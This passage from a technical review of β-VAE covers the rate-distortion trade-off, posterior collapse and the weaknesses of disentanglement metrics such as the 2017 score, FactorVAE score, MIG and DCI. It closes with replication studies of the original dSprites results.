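| Variance λ | Nats at β = 1 | Error at β = 1 | Nats at β = 4 | Error at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.386 | 1 | 0.693 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 1 | 0.203 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2.629 | 3 | 0.896 | 10 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the rate from 2.63 to 0.90 nats, more than triples the squared error and removes the weakest direction. Distortion is half the squared error, so it rises by 3.5 nats while the rate falls by 1.73. At β = 1 this change would increase the total loss, but at β = 4 the lower rate reduces the loss by 6.9 nats, which more than offsets the added distortion. At β = 16 the last remaining direction disappears and the squared error reaches 24, the total variance of the data.

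In this linear model, a larger β worsens reconstruction without making the latents more independent. Over the whole dataset, a latent has variance $v^2\lambda+s^2$, which equals $(1-\beta/\lambda)+\beta/\lambda=1$ for a kept direction and 1 for a dropped one. The aggregated posterior $q(z)$ is therefore exactly the standard normal prior at every β, so the latents are always independent. With no mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior, the KL term consists entirely of mutual information, and a larger β can only remove information. Real images are not Gaussian, and Hoffman and Johnson measured 8.35 nats of mismatch, which a larger β could also reduce. Still, the linear case shows that a larger KL weight does not always make the latents more independent.

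This solution agrees with published ones. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best linear VAE is the same model as probabilistic principal component analysis. The decoder weight for a direction is $\sqrt{\lambda-\sigma^2}$ and the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/\lambda$, where $\sigma^2$ is the decoder's noise variance. Replacing $\sigma^2$ with β gives the values above, as expected if β acts as decoder noise. Bae and colleagues give the same solution with β written explicitly. If the noise variance is not 1, the threshold for keeping a direction becomes λ > βσ². Lucas and colleagues also prove that each decoder column follows a single principal component, which matters for why latents line up with factors.

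Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, obtain the same rate and distortion for data with one signal direction in background noise, in the limit of unlimited training images. They note that the resulting curve is the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian source. No compression scheme could have a lower error at the same rate, so the extra error at β = 4 doesn't come from a poor encoder.

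With little data, though, a somewhat larger β can help the decoder recover the true signal, which is different from reconstructing the training images. Ichikawa and Hukushima found that β = 1.5 recovered the signal better than β = 1 when the number of images was between 1 and about 2.6 times the number of data dimensions. With more images, β = 1 was best.

### Which factors disappear first

In the linear model, the direction with the smallest variance is lost first as β increases. For images, the matching quantity is how much a factor changes the pixels, summed over the whole picture. Moving a 10×10 white square sideways by 10 pixels on a black background changes 200 pixels. Enlarging it to 12×12 changes 44. Turning it by 45 degrees, the angle at which a square differs most from its original orientation, changes only about 34, all near the corners. If the latent code omits the angle, the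 decoder can output intermediate probabilities near the corners with little added error, but if it omits the position, the decoder gets almost the whole square wrong.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, the DeepMind group tested this order on dSprites. They left out the image encoder and gave the network the true factors. The network multiplied each factor by a learned scale, added Gaussian noise of learned size and decoded the result into an image, so each factor had its own channel and its own KL. A strong penalty kept the total KL close to a target, which the group raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during a single training run.

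Below 5 nats only the horizontal and vertical positions had any KL, and they shared it equally. The KL of scale began to rise at around 6 nats. The group printed reconstructions at four points of the run:

| Total KL (nats) | What the reconstructions show |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | position only, as a blurred shape |
| 7.3 | position and scale |
| 15.4 | position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 | position, scale, shape and rotation, at high quality |

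The experiment fixed the KL rather than β, but the two are linked through the slope of the rate-distortion curve, so a larger β corresponds to a lower capacity. A β-VAE whose KL settles near 7 nats should reconstruct a shape in the right place and at the right size, but with a blurry outline. The network received each factor in a separate channel, so the experiment shows the order in which factors improve reconstruction enough to justify their KL, but it gives no evidence that a network trained on images alone would separate them.

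These KL values also overstate the information in the code. The factors of dSprites have 737,280 combinations, so a code can carry at most $\ln 737{,}280\approx13.5$ nats about them. At a total KL of 23.8 nats, at least 10.3 nats must come from mismatch between the distribution of codes and the prior. Some mismatch is hard to avoid for a factor such as shape, which has only three values. When the noise is small enough to tell them apart, the channel's codes form three separate peaks instead of a bell curve. A larger β therefore also penalises encoding factors whose distributions differ from the prior.

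The order in which details are lost depends on the loss as well as on the images. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* that natural images vary mostly along a few directions in pixel space. Squared error weights all pixels equally, even those showing small details that matter to people, so the encoder uses its rate on these few directions and leaves the others near the prior.

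Strano and colleagues compared squared error with adversarial losses and with perceptual losses, which compare the features a pretrained network computes from the two images. They trained VAEs on the CelebA faces at five values of β from 0.1 to 5, gradually replacing squared error with the perceptual loss. The rate fell at every β as the perceptual loss's share grew. At a fixed rate, a larger share spread the information more evenly over the latents. So two models with the same β, or even the same rate, can lose different details if their reconstruction losses differ.

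### Posterior collapse

A latent has collapsed when its posterior matches the prior for practically every image. It then carries no information, and the decoder ignores it. Lucas and colleagues count a latent as collapsed if its KL is below a small threshold ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. They set δ to 0.01 throughout.

Some collapse is useful in a β-VAE, since a model with more latents than factors should leave the spare ones at the prior. Collapse becomes harmful when β is so large that encoding a real factor adds more to the weighted KL term than it removes from the reconstruction loss, as with the direction of variance 2 in the example. If β keeps increasing, every latent eventually collapses to the prior, and the decoder produces one average image for all inputs.

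*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) derives the exact conditions for collapse in a linear model. Collapse is complete when βσ² is at least as large as the largest variance in the data, and partial when βσ² reaches only some of the variances. Ichikawa and Hukushima found that β above the total variance of the signal direction leads to what they call "inevitable posterior collapse" regardless of dataset size.

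Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to nonlinear networks with Gaussian decoders. They trained a convolutional β-VAE with eight latents and a decoder noise variance of 1 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The largest variance of the preprocessed images along any direction was 22.15, and the KL fell to zero at a β of about 22.15, as predicted. In their other experiments, the latents seemed to collapse one after another as the noise grew, as the linear model implies. They prove only that, above the threshold, no small change to a fully collapsed model improves the objective, so a very different model might still do better.

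Higgins and colleagues set β to 250 on CelebA, and not every latent collapsed. This is consistent with the threshold, which compares βσ² with variances summed over thousands of pixels.

Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. The usual explanation is the KL term, but Lucas and colleagues argue that, in the linear case, the ELBO adds no bad local optima that the exact likelihood lacks. If the assumed noise is too large, even a model trained on the exact likelihood ignores directions in which the data vary little, because it can account for them as noise. They therefore attribute collapse to the noise level and recommend learning it. Wang and Ziyin disagree with this remedy because they found that collapse can occur whether the noise is learned or fixed. They attribute collapse to the part of the KL term that penalises the spread of the posterior means, the $\mu_j^2$ in the closed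 form. In their model, collapse begins at the same threshold whether the posterior variances are learned or fixed at the prior's value.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that a latent collapses exactly when its value makes no difference to the probability of the data. A dropped direction in the linear model meets this condition because its decoder weight is zero. The theorem describes the collapsed state, and the thresholds predict which values of β lead to it.

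The dispute matters less for β-VAE because, with a Gaussian decoder, raising β has the same effect on the optimum as raising the assumed noise variance. The experiments of Lucas and colleagues, which varied the noise variance, can therefore be read as a sweep over β. They trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL stayed below 0.01 nats. No latents collapsed with the variance fixed at 0.01, but 3% did at 0.1, 27% at 1 and 90% at 10, while the average KL fell from 696 nats to 29. The pattern was less regular on CelebA, where 33% collapsed at a variance of 0.1 but only 3% at 1.

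How many latents collapse in a deep network depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum. When Lucas and colleagues let the MNIST models learn the noise variance, a run that started at 10 ended at 1.32 with 74% of its latents collapsed, while a run that started at 0.01 ended at 1.19 with 23% collapsed. The final noise levels were similar, so the difference in collapse came mostly from the training path. The run with more collapsed latents had a slightly better ELBO, −1,022 against −1,031.

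## The 2017 disentanglement score and what it misses

The reconstruction loss measures how much a larger β degrades reconstruction. Disentanglement is harder to measure because the objective doesn't include the generative factors. Higgins and colleagues therefore use images with known factors. Their score is based on the idea that if two images share the value of a factor, the latent for that factor should barely differ between them. They don't just test whether the latents are correlated, because independent latents can still mix factors.

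### How the score works

The score is the accuracy of a small classifier, and the procedure has five steps.

1. Pick one of the $K$ factors at random, for example scale.
2. Draw two sets of factor values at random, then copy the scale from one set to the other. The two sets now share their scale and usually differ in everything else.
3. Render both images, encode them, and keep the means $\mu$ of their posteriors.
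4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $L$ pairs, with a new shared scale for each pair, and average the absolute differences latent by latent:

$$d=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\mu(x_{1,l})-\mu(x_{2,l})\right|.$$

5. Label the vector $d$ "scale". Produce many such labelled vectors, train a linear classifier to name the factor from $d$, and report its accuracy on new ones.

The classifier is a single linear layer, chosen because it is too simple to untangle a nonlinear code by itself. Taking differences between the latent codes of two images removes much of what is specific to those images. On dSprites the group scored four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation), so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Shape was not scored, so a code's score doesn't drop if no latent captures it.

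The group trained ten copies of each model and evaluated each copy three times. The published averages exclude the lower half of the thirty scores, which the group discarded to control for runs that had diverged.

A perfect code could have each latent equal one factor, rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Two independent draws from that range differ by 1/3 on average. If scale is the shared factor, the scale latent has an average difference of exactly 0 and the other three have about 1/3. With 200 pairs, the random error in each of those three averages is about 0.017, so the classifier finds the latent with zero difference every time and the score is 100%.

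### A code can lose a factor and still score 100%

Now remove rotation from the code, leaving one latent each for $x$, $y$ and scale. The average differences are:

| Shared factor | $x$ latent | $y$ latent | Scale latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $y$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scale | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rotation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A linear classifier can separate the four rows. For $x$, $y$ and scale, one such classifier outputs minus the average difference in the matching latent, and for rotation it outputs the constant −1/6. It predicts the factor with the highest output. If $x$ is shared, the outputs are 0, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/6, so it predicts $x$. If rotation is shared, the first three outputs are all −1/3, so it predicts rotation. It identifies rotation correctly because none of the average differences is near zero, and the score is 100% even though the code contains no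 information about rotation.

Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that got a perfect score on the 2017 metric even though it ignored orientation. The model used three latents, which encoded horizontal position, vertical position and scale.

The same reasoning applies to a code that cleanly represents any $m$ of the $K$ factors and omits the others, where $m < K$. The omitted factors all produce the same vector, so the classifier gets only one of them right, and the score is $(m+1)/K$. With four factors, a code that represents only the two positions scores 75%, and a code that represents none of the factors scores 25%.

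Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, raise a different objection to this formula. If disentanglement means that each latent responds to one factor, a code with a single such latent is disentangled, yet with four factors it scores only 50%. The score thus combines whether each latent responds to one factor with whether the code captures all the factors, and measures neither exactly.

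A β-VAE often fails to encode one factor. Of the four scored factors in dSprites, rotation improves reconstruction the least relative to the KL needed to encode it, so it is likely to be the first factor lost as β rises. The 2017 score cannot detect that loss.

### Codes that mix factors

The score can also tolerate latents that combine factors. Suppose two factors $a$ and $b$ are encoded with the mixed code from the first section, $z_1=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If a pair shares $a$, only $b$ varies, and both latents differ by $|\Delta b|/\sqrt2$. If the pair shares $b$, both differ by $|\Delta a|/\sqrt2$. The classifier can only guess when $a$ and $b$ have the same range, but when the ranges differ, it can use the size of the differences to identify the shared factor.

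If instead $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and $b$ from 0 to 0.5, the average difference in both latents is 0.118 when $a$ is shared and 0.236 when $b$ is shared. A threshold at 0.177 then identifies the shared factor almost every time, although each latent still depends on both factors.

Unequal ranges are normal in a β-VAE. The score uses the posterior means, which spread more widely for factors that matter more to the reconstruction. In the linear model of the previous section, the means of a latent have variance $1-\beta/\lambda$. At β = 4, this variance is 0.75 for the direction of variance 16 and 0.33 for the direction of variance 6.

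With more than two factors, the 2017 score can miss mixing even when all ranges are equal. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the available scores, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built codes directly from eight artificial factors, without training a network. Each latent was a weighted sum of two neighbouring factors, and the 2017 score was perfect even when the weights were equal. When two samples have the same value for one factor, the average difference between them falls from about 0.23 to 0.17 in the two latents that contain that factor. Each factor has its own pair of latents, so the classifier only has to learn which pair goes with which factor.

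### Dependence on the settings

The last example needs a large $L$, because noise hides the gap between 0.23 and 0.17 when there are only a few pairs. The random error in $d$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt L$, so a classifier given enough pairs can use very small systematic differences between factors. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* shows the effect on 20 ordinary VAEs. As $L$ grew, the scores rose, the gaps between the models narrowed, and their ranking changed.

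Kim and Mnih found that the score of one fixed model also kept improving the longer they trained the classifier. They settled on $L=200$ and 10,000 training steps, which took about 30 minutes of GPU time per evaluation and was the most computation they could manage. Two groups can therefore get different 2017 scores for the same model, and scores from different papers can be safely compared only if the papers use the same settings.

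### Three replacements

Kim and Mnih proposed the FactorVAE score in the same paper as the FactorVAE method. It fixes one factor across a batch of images and lets the others vary. It then divides each latent's variance over the batch by its variance over the dataset and records which latent has the lowest result, excluding latents that have collapsed to the prior. A majority vote replaces the trained classifier, assigning each latent to the factor that was fixed most often when that latent had the lowest result. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment gives the right factor. The evaluation takes a few seconds and has no optimiser to tune.

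When the code leaves out rotation, fixing rotation leaves all three latents at full variance, so which one has the lowest variance is a matter of chance. Each latent is already assigned to another factor, so the classifier never predicts rotation and the score is 75%. The 45-degree mixture also fails, because fixing either factor lowers the variance of both latents by the same proportion.

The FactorVAE score still accepts a code that only leans towards the right factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give an example with three independent Gaussian factors and these latents:

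$$\begin{aligned}c_1&=0.5f_1+0.4f_2+0.5f_3\\c_2&=0.4f_1+0.5f_2+0.5f_3\\c_3&=0.4f_1+0.4f_2+0.6f_3\end{aligned}$$

Fixing $f_1$ reduces $c_1$ to 62% of its variance and the other two latents to 76% of theirs. Likewise, fixing $f_2$ reduces $c_2$ the most, and fixing $f_3$ reduces $c_3$ the most. The score is therefore 1, even though every latent depends heavily on every factor.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* introduces the mutual information gap (MIG), which needs no classifier. For each factor $v_k$, it finds the two latents that carry the most information about that factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger:

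$$\text{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j^{(k)}}I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $j^{(k)}$ is the latent that carries the most information about $v_k$. Dividing by the entropy $H(v_k)$ puts each gap on a scale from 0 to 1. If no latent encodes rotation and the other three factors each have a gap of 1, the MIG is 0.75. In the 45-degree mixture with equal ranges, both latents carry the same amount of information about each factor, so both gaps are 0.

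The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether one latent holds a factor alone, so it penalises a code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine. Carbonneau and colleagues reported a MIG of 0 for such a code. A code that stores rotation in two equally informative latents therefore scores no better than one that omits rotation. The MIG also misses the opposite fault, since one latent that holds two factors can still have a large gap for both.

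Eastwood and Williams proposed the third replacement in 2018 and split it into three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train a model to predict each factor from the whole code and read off how much it relies on each latent. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $j$ for predicting factor $i$. Dividing by the latent's total importance gives shares $p_{ij}$, and the disentanglement of latent $j$ is

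$$D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if latent $j$ helps predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. With four factors, a latent split evenly between two of them has a $D_j$ of 0.5. The overall disentanglement score is the average of $D_j$ over latents, weighted by their total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares over the latents, so it drops when a factor is spread over several latents. Informativeness is how accurately the latents predict the factors, so it drops when a factor is missing from the latents.

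The three numbers have to be read together. Sepliarskaia and colleagues construct a code for two factors in which one latent is important for only one factor. The other latent has a tenth as much importance, split 9 to 1 between the factors. The code's disentanglement score is 0.957, because the weaker latent has little weight in the average.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, computed all four scores for codes that they defined by hand. A selection:

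| Code | 2017 score | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors rotated into one another | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Factors entangled in another way | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| One latent per factor, nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same code for every image | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant code scores 0.33 on the first two scores, which is the level of guessing. The rotated code is close to perfect on the 2017 score but at chance on the FactorVAE score. The other entangled code scores highly on both.

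### How far the scores agree

Kim and Mnih compared the 2017 and FactorVAE scores as a sanity check and found a Pearson correlation of 0.404, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.444 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.310. These values are weak for two scores that share the same idea and differ mainly in the classifier, though Kim and Mnih describe the positive correlation as fairly high, as they expected. Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.310 means that the two scores rank about two-thirds of model pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance.

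*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* reports a similar comparison for 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and different random seeds. The 2017 score and the MIG mostly gave the same models their highest values. They differed most on one model, which ranked above 75% of the others on the 2017 score but above only 26% on the MIG. In that model, only scale had a clean latent. The two position factors were mixed, and two latents encoded rotation in opposite directions.

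Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two image collections, Cars3D and SmallNORB, with β from 0.001 to 100 and between 2 and 64 latents. They then ranked the models by each disentanglement score. Many of the rankings were weakly correlated and some were negatively correlated, so two people using different scores to tune β could choose different models.

Their review recommends DCI with a random forest predictor as the best all-round score. It was the slowest score they tested, and it needs careful tuning because an overfitted forest underestimates disentanglement. They advise using scores that hold a factor fixed, including the 2017 and FactorVAE scores, only "with great caution". They also recommend measuring each property separately, and give β-VAE as a case where this matters. Raising β can make the latents more disentangled while removing information, and a single score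 that responds to both changes cannot distinguish them.

Researchers have not settled on that recommendation. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, still call a reliable and consistent score a major challenge, and propose a new metric. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) traces the disagreement to the lack of a shared definition of disentanglement. A more recent method paper, *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025), notes that there is no standard metric and reports MIG, DCI and a third score, which measures how much better the best single latent predicts a factor than the second-best does.

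## The 2017 results and attempts to repeat them

Higgins and colleagues supported their claims for β-VAE with scores on dSprites, where every image is labelled with its true factor values, and with latent traversals on CelebA, 3D Chairs and 3D Faces, which lack complete labels. Several other groups have since tried to reproduce the dSprites scores, with mixed results.

### The dSprites experiment

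The group trained a fully connected β-VAE with β = 4 and ten latents. An ordinary VAE (β = 1) and an untrained VAE had the same architecture. The group also trained DC-IGN and InfoGAN on dSprites, and computed the first ten components of the images by principal component analysis (PCA) and by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. For each code, a linear classifier predicted the fixed factor in 5,000 test vectors.

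| Code | 2017 score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN (semi-supervised) | 99.3 ± 0.1% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23 ± 0.1% |
| PCA | 84.9 ± 0.4% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 ± 0.9% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.58 ± 0.5% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 ± 0.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 ± 2.5% |
| ICA | 42.03 ± 10.6% |

Guessing gives 25%, but raw pixels and an untrained network reach about 45%. The ordinary VAE is a weak baseline, scoring 23 points below PCA, a linear method. The ICA figure is weak because memory limits forced the group to run ICA on two of the three shapes at a time and average the results from the three pairs.

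Two features of the procedure change how to read the 99.23%: the group did not score shape, and it discarded the lower half of each model's thirty scores. It wanted to exclude a few runs that had diverged, but the rule removes far more than a few. If five copies of a model scored 99% and the other five 70%, the full average would be 84.5% and the published one 99%. (Higgins and colleagues had applied the same rule in their 2016 preprint, without giving a reason.)

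The rule also raises the average more for models whose scores vary more. When scores follow a bell curve, the better half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of the whole set. The gain is 12 points for a model with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 0.8 points for one with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ±0.1% beside the β-VAE score covers only the runs the group kept.

Traversals of the β = 4 model support its lead over the VAE. As in the 2016 preprint, horizontal position, vertical position and scale had one latent each, and rotation had two. The rotation latents behaved roughly as a sine and a cosine, repeating once per turn for the heart, twice for the oval and four times for the square. No latent corresponded to shape. In the VAE (β = 1), one latent encoded rotation and every other latent mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues called the β = 4 code "good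 (while not perfect)".

### Reading the factor values back

An appendix to the 2017 paper describes a second test, in which a linear classifier predicts the actual value of each factor from the code. Unlike the first test, this one includes shape. The guessing row below is calculated from the number of values each factor can take.

| Code | Shape | Scale | Rotation | x-position | y-position | Average |
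|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 50.08% | 43.03% | 20.36% | 52.25% | 49.5% | 43.04% |
| PCA | 43.38% | 36.08% | 5.96% | 60.66% | 60.15% | 41.25% |
| DC-IGN | 44.82% | 45.92% | 15.89% | 47.64% | 45.88% | 40.03% |
| ICA | 59.6% | 34.4% | 7.61% | 25.96% | 25.12% | 30.54% |
| InfoGAN | 44.47% | 40.91% | 6.39% | 27.51% | 23.73% | 28.60% |
| VAE | 41.55% | 24.07% | 8% | 16.5% | 18.72% | 21.77% |
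| Untrained VAE | 39.44% | 25.33% | 6.09% | 16.69% | 14.39% | 20.39% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 16.7% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 11.8% |

β-VAE has the best average, but its lead of 14 points over PCA on the 2017 score shrinks to less than 2 here. Rotation is the only single factor on which it comes first. PCA is better on both positions, ICA on shape and DC-IGN on scale.

The test does not measure disentangling directly, as the group notes. The classifier can combine all ten components, so PCA can spread a factor over several of them without lowering its accuracy. The test also counts near misses as errors, so a code that places a shape to within one of the 32 position steps can still get a low accuracy.

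Even so, the table weakens the group's conclusion that β-VAE scored about as well as the true factor values and so had learned a very good disentangled representation. The linear classifier got four out of five rotation angles wrong, and the 2017 score does not reflect this because a code can omit rotation and still get 100%.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, also found rotation to be the weak point. They trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and obtained high overall scores on a set of information-based measures. When they evaluated the same code on orientation and scale alone, only one latent was active, so orientation had no latent of its own. They also trained a β-VAE on objects that varied only in hue and scale. Hue is circular, but the latent most closely tied to it covered only an arc of the circle, and the arc differed between starting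 images.

### What the traversals can show

On the other three datasets the group compared pictures.

| Dataset | β | What single latents changed in β-VAE | What the VAE did at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 250 | head angle, emotion, hair style, skin colour, age and gender, image saturation | mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender |
| 3D Chairs | 5 | azimuth, width, leg style | mixed width with azimuth and leg style |
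| 3D Faces | 20 | azimuth, elevation, lighting | separated lighting and elevation, but changed azimuth less smoothly |

According to the group, InfoGAN learned either the azimuth or the width of a chair in its continuous code, while a single β-VAE learned azimuth, width and leg style. The β-VAE also drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, which did not appear in the training images. InfoGAN found some factors that β-VAE did not cleanly separate, such as sunglasses in CelebA. For these three datasets the group reprinted the InfoGAN and DC-IGN pictures from the original papers, so the comparison is between pictures that different teams chose from their own models.

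The traversals are good evidence that β-VAE separates features a viewer would name, and that it does so better than a VAE with the same network. They can't establish that the model recovered the factors behind the images.

People name each latent after seeing how it changes the image. In the model trained on CelebA, varying one latent changes the generated face from an elderly man to a younger woman, and Higgins and colleagues label it "age/gender". By the paper's definition, this latent is disentangled only if age and gender are a single factor, and CelebA provides no way to determine whether they are.

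A traversal also runs from code to image, so it shows what the decoder draws when one latent changes, but not whether the encoder changes other latents too when a real face turns. Testing that requires encoding images that differ only in the face's rotation, which takes a dataset with known factors. Without such a dataset, nobody can count the factors missing from the code either.

CelebA has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "wavy hair" and "wearing hat", and Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) used them for a partial check in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. The β-VAE paper's score, with attributes in place of factors, was 7.5% for a VAE, 8.1% at β = 4 and 6.4% at β = 32. A different score, the gap between the best and second-best single latent for predicting an attribute, rose about tenfold between β = 1 and β = 32. Accuracy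 at predicting attributes from the whole code fell, from 70.2% at β = 1 to 63.7% at β = 8 for wavy hair and from 83.9% to 80.5% for gender. So a larger β concentrated attributes in single latents, but the code lost some information about them. Attributes are a rough substitute for factors, since many of them occur together.

### How β and the data affect the score

Higgins and colleagues trained models on dSprites with different β and different numbers of latents, up to 200. For each number of latents, the 2017 score rose and then fell as β grew. They found that β generally had to be above 1 for good disentangling, and that the best normalised β rose with the number of latents.

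Part of that rise comes from the normalisation, which multiplies β by the number of latents. Increasing the latents from 10 to 200 would raise the best normalised value twentyfold even if the best β stayed the same.

The group explains both ends of the inverted U by capacity. If β is too low, the code has room to mix factors freely. If β is too high, the code has less capacity than the data has factors, and the group expects it to mix them all together. The upper end has a simpler explanation. The same lab later found that a code with a small KL keeps position and drops the other factors. A code that cleanly keeps two of the four scored factors gets 75%, so the score would fall at high β even without mixing.

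High disentanglement scores tended to come with blurry reconstructions, and the sharpest reconstructions came from entangled codes. Higgins and colleagues concluded that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to disentangling, and that users of β-VAE should not insist on perfect images. They also wrote that the right architecture and β can often give both good disentangling and good reconstructions. Kumar and colleagues measured reconstruction error on dSprites. The error per pixel was 0.0017 for a VAE, 0.0032 at β = 4 and 0.0113 at β = 60, where they say every generated sample "looks like a hazy blob".

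The score also depends on how finely the dataset samples each factor. In another appendix experiment, the group trained β = 4 models on subsets of dSprites that left out more and more factor values, so that neighbouring images of a moving or turning shape differed in more pixels. The score fell as the steps between factor values widened, and further tuning did not fix this. The number of images was not the main cause, since a subset with about 55% of the images but the original fine steps still gave a disentangled code. The group called these results preliminary.

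The headline score may not carry over fully to other data, because dSprites is a favourable case by design. In the documentation for *dSprites*, Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe the dataset as a "unit test" of disentanglement and explain that they chose the smallest steps that still kept all images different. A collection of photographs seldom includes the same object at 32 evenly spaced positions.

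### Repeating the dSprites scores

In the fullest replication, *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues at Oxford rebuilt the fully connected model and the score, trained each model with four seeds and kept every run. They scored the codes on the original four factors and on all five.

| Model | Four factors, average | Four factors, median | Five factors, average | Five factors, median | 2017 paper, four factors |
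|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 81.89 ± 2.33% | 81.82% | 65.13 ± 4.98% | 64.79% | not reported |
| β = 1 | 82.39 ± 5.79% | 81.37% | 64.31 ± 6.56% | 63.79% | 61.58% |
| β = 4 | 89.09 ± 15.82% | 95.15% | 74.53 ± 15.06% | 76.62% | 99.23% |
| β = 10 | 86.86 ± 15.5% | 88.81% | 76.77 ± 11.44% | 79.67% | not reported |
| PCA | 88.95 ± 3.89% | 89.91% | 69.79 ± 4.22% | 71.53% | 84.9% |
| ICA | 83.94 ± 2.16% | 84.12% | 68.99 ± 1.68% | 69.38% | 42.03% |

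On the four factors, β-VAE with β = 4 scores about 7 points higher than the VAE on average, compared with a 38-point margin in the 2017 paper. Its score is level with PCA's. Neither comparison is precise, because there are only four seeds and the standard deviation is near 16 points.

Fil and colleagues suspect that the discarded runs account for the smaller gap. The scores at β = 4 support this. If each seed contributed one score, an average of 89.09% and a median of 95.15% mean that the worst run scored between 66% and 71%, and that the better two averaged at least 95%. Under the 2017 rule, the Oxford result would have been close to the original one.

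But discarding runs cannot explain the ordinary VAE's low score in the 2017 paper. That score, 61.58%, is already the average of the better half of the runs, while Fil and colleagues got 82.39% with every run included and Kumar and colleagues got 81.3%. Two independent groups found scores about 20 points higher than the 2017 paper did, so much of β-VAE's original lead came from that low baseline.

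Classifier settings are one possible cause. Higgins and colleagues gave no value for $L$, the number of image pairs averaged into each vector. When Fil and colleagues raised it from 16 to 256, scores rose, most of all for PCA and ICA, and the β-VAEs became harder to tell apart. They attribute their much better ICA result to careful tuning. Replacing the linear classifier with a neural network or a random forest changed the average dSprites score by only about 3 points.

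Later researchers have obtained near-perfect scores, though the β that produces them varies from one setup to another. Fil and colleagues' conclusion that neither they nor later researchers could reproduce the original results is too strong. *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin, 2018) followed the 2017 procedure closely, with a fully connected network, ten copies of each model, three evaluations per copy and the lower half of the scores discarded. It used 16 latents and nine values of β from 1 to 100, and its β-VAEs reached essentially 100% on the four factors. Kumar and colleagues got only 80.7% at β = 4, slightly below their VAE, but 95.7% at β = 60.

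Adding shape as a fifth factor lowers every score. The best β-VAE of Rubenstein and colleagues scored 85.4% on five factors, with a reconstruction error of 156.1. Among their models that scored over 98% on four factors, the lowest error was 114.8. A higher score on five factors is possible, since a different kind of autoencoder in the same study reached 98.8% with an error of 94.0.

A drop of this size suggests that more than shape is missing. A code that lacked only shape would still score 100% on five factors, because the score doesn't fall when one factor is missing. A code that lacked both shape and rotation would score 80% on five factors and 100% on the original four. Most of the five-factor results for β-VAE are closer to 80% than to 100%. This is only a plausible reading, since mixed latents could also produce these scores, but it fits the poor prediction of rotation in the 2017 paper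 and Kim and Mnih's model that did not encode orientation.

### Other networks and harder images

Fil and colleagues then switched to a convolutional network, the type that most later work uses. Median scores on dSprites rose, often to nearly 100% on four factors and around 90% on five. β-VAE also did very well on 3D Shapes, where the scores of PCA and ICA dropped sharply. Changing the architecture made a large difference at the same β, although Higgins and colleagues had described the method as robust to such choices.

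Fil and colleagues tested β-VAE on MPI3D, a robot-arm dataset, using the simplified rendering rather than the camera images and training three seeds per setting. The score was highest at β = 0.1, the smallest value tested, followed by β = 1. Scores were low at every setting, and the average over all values of β was 33% to 36%, depending on the classifier. Guessing among the seven factors gives 14%.

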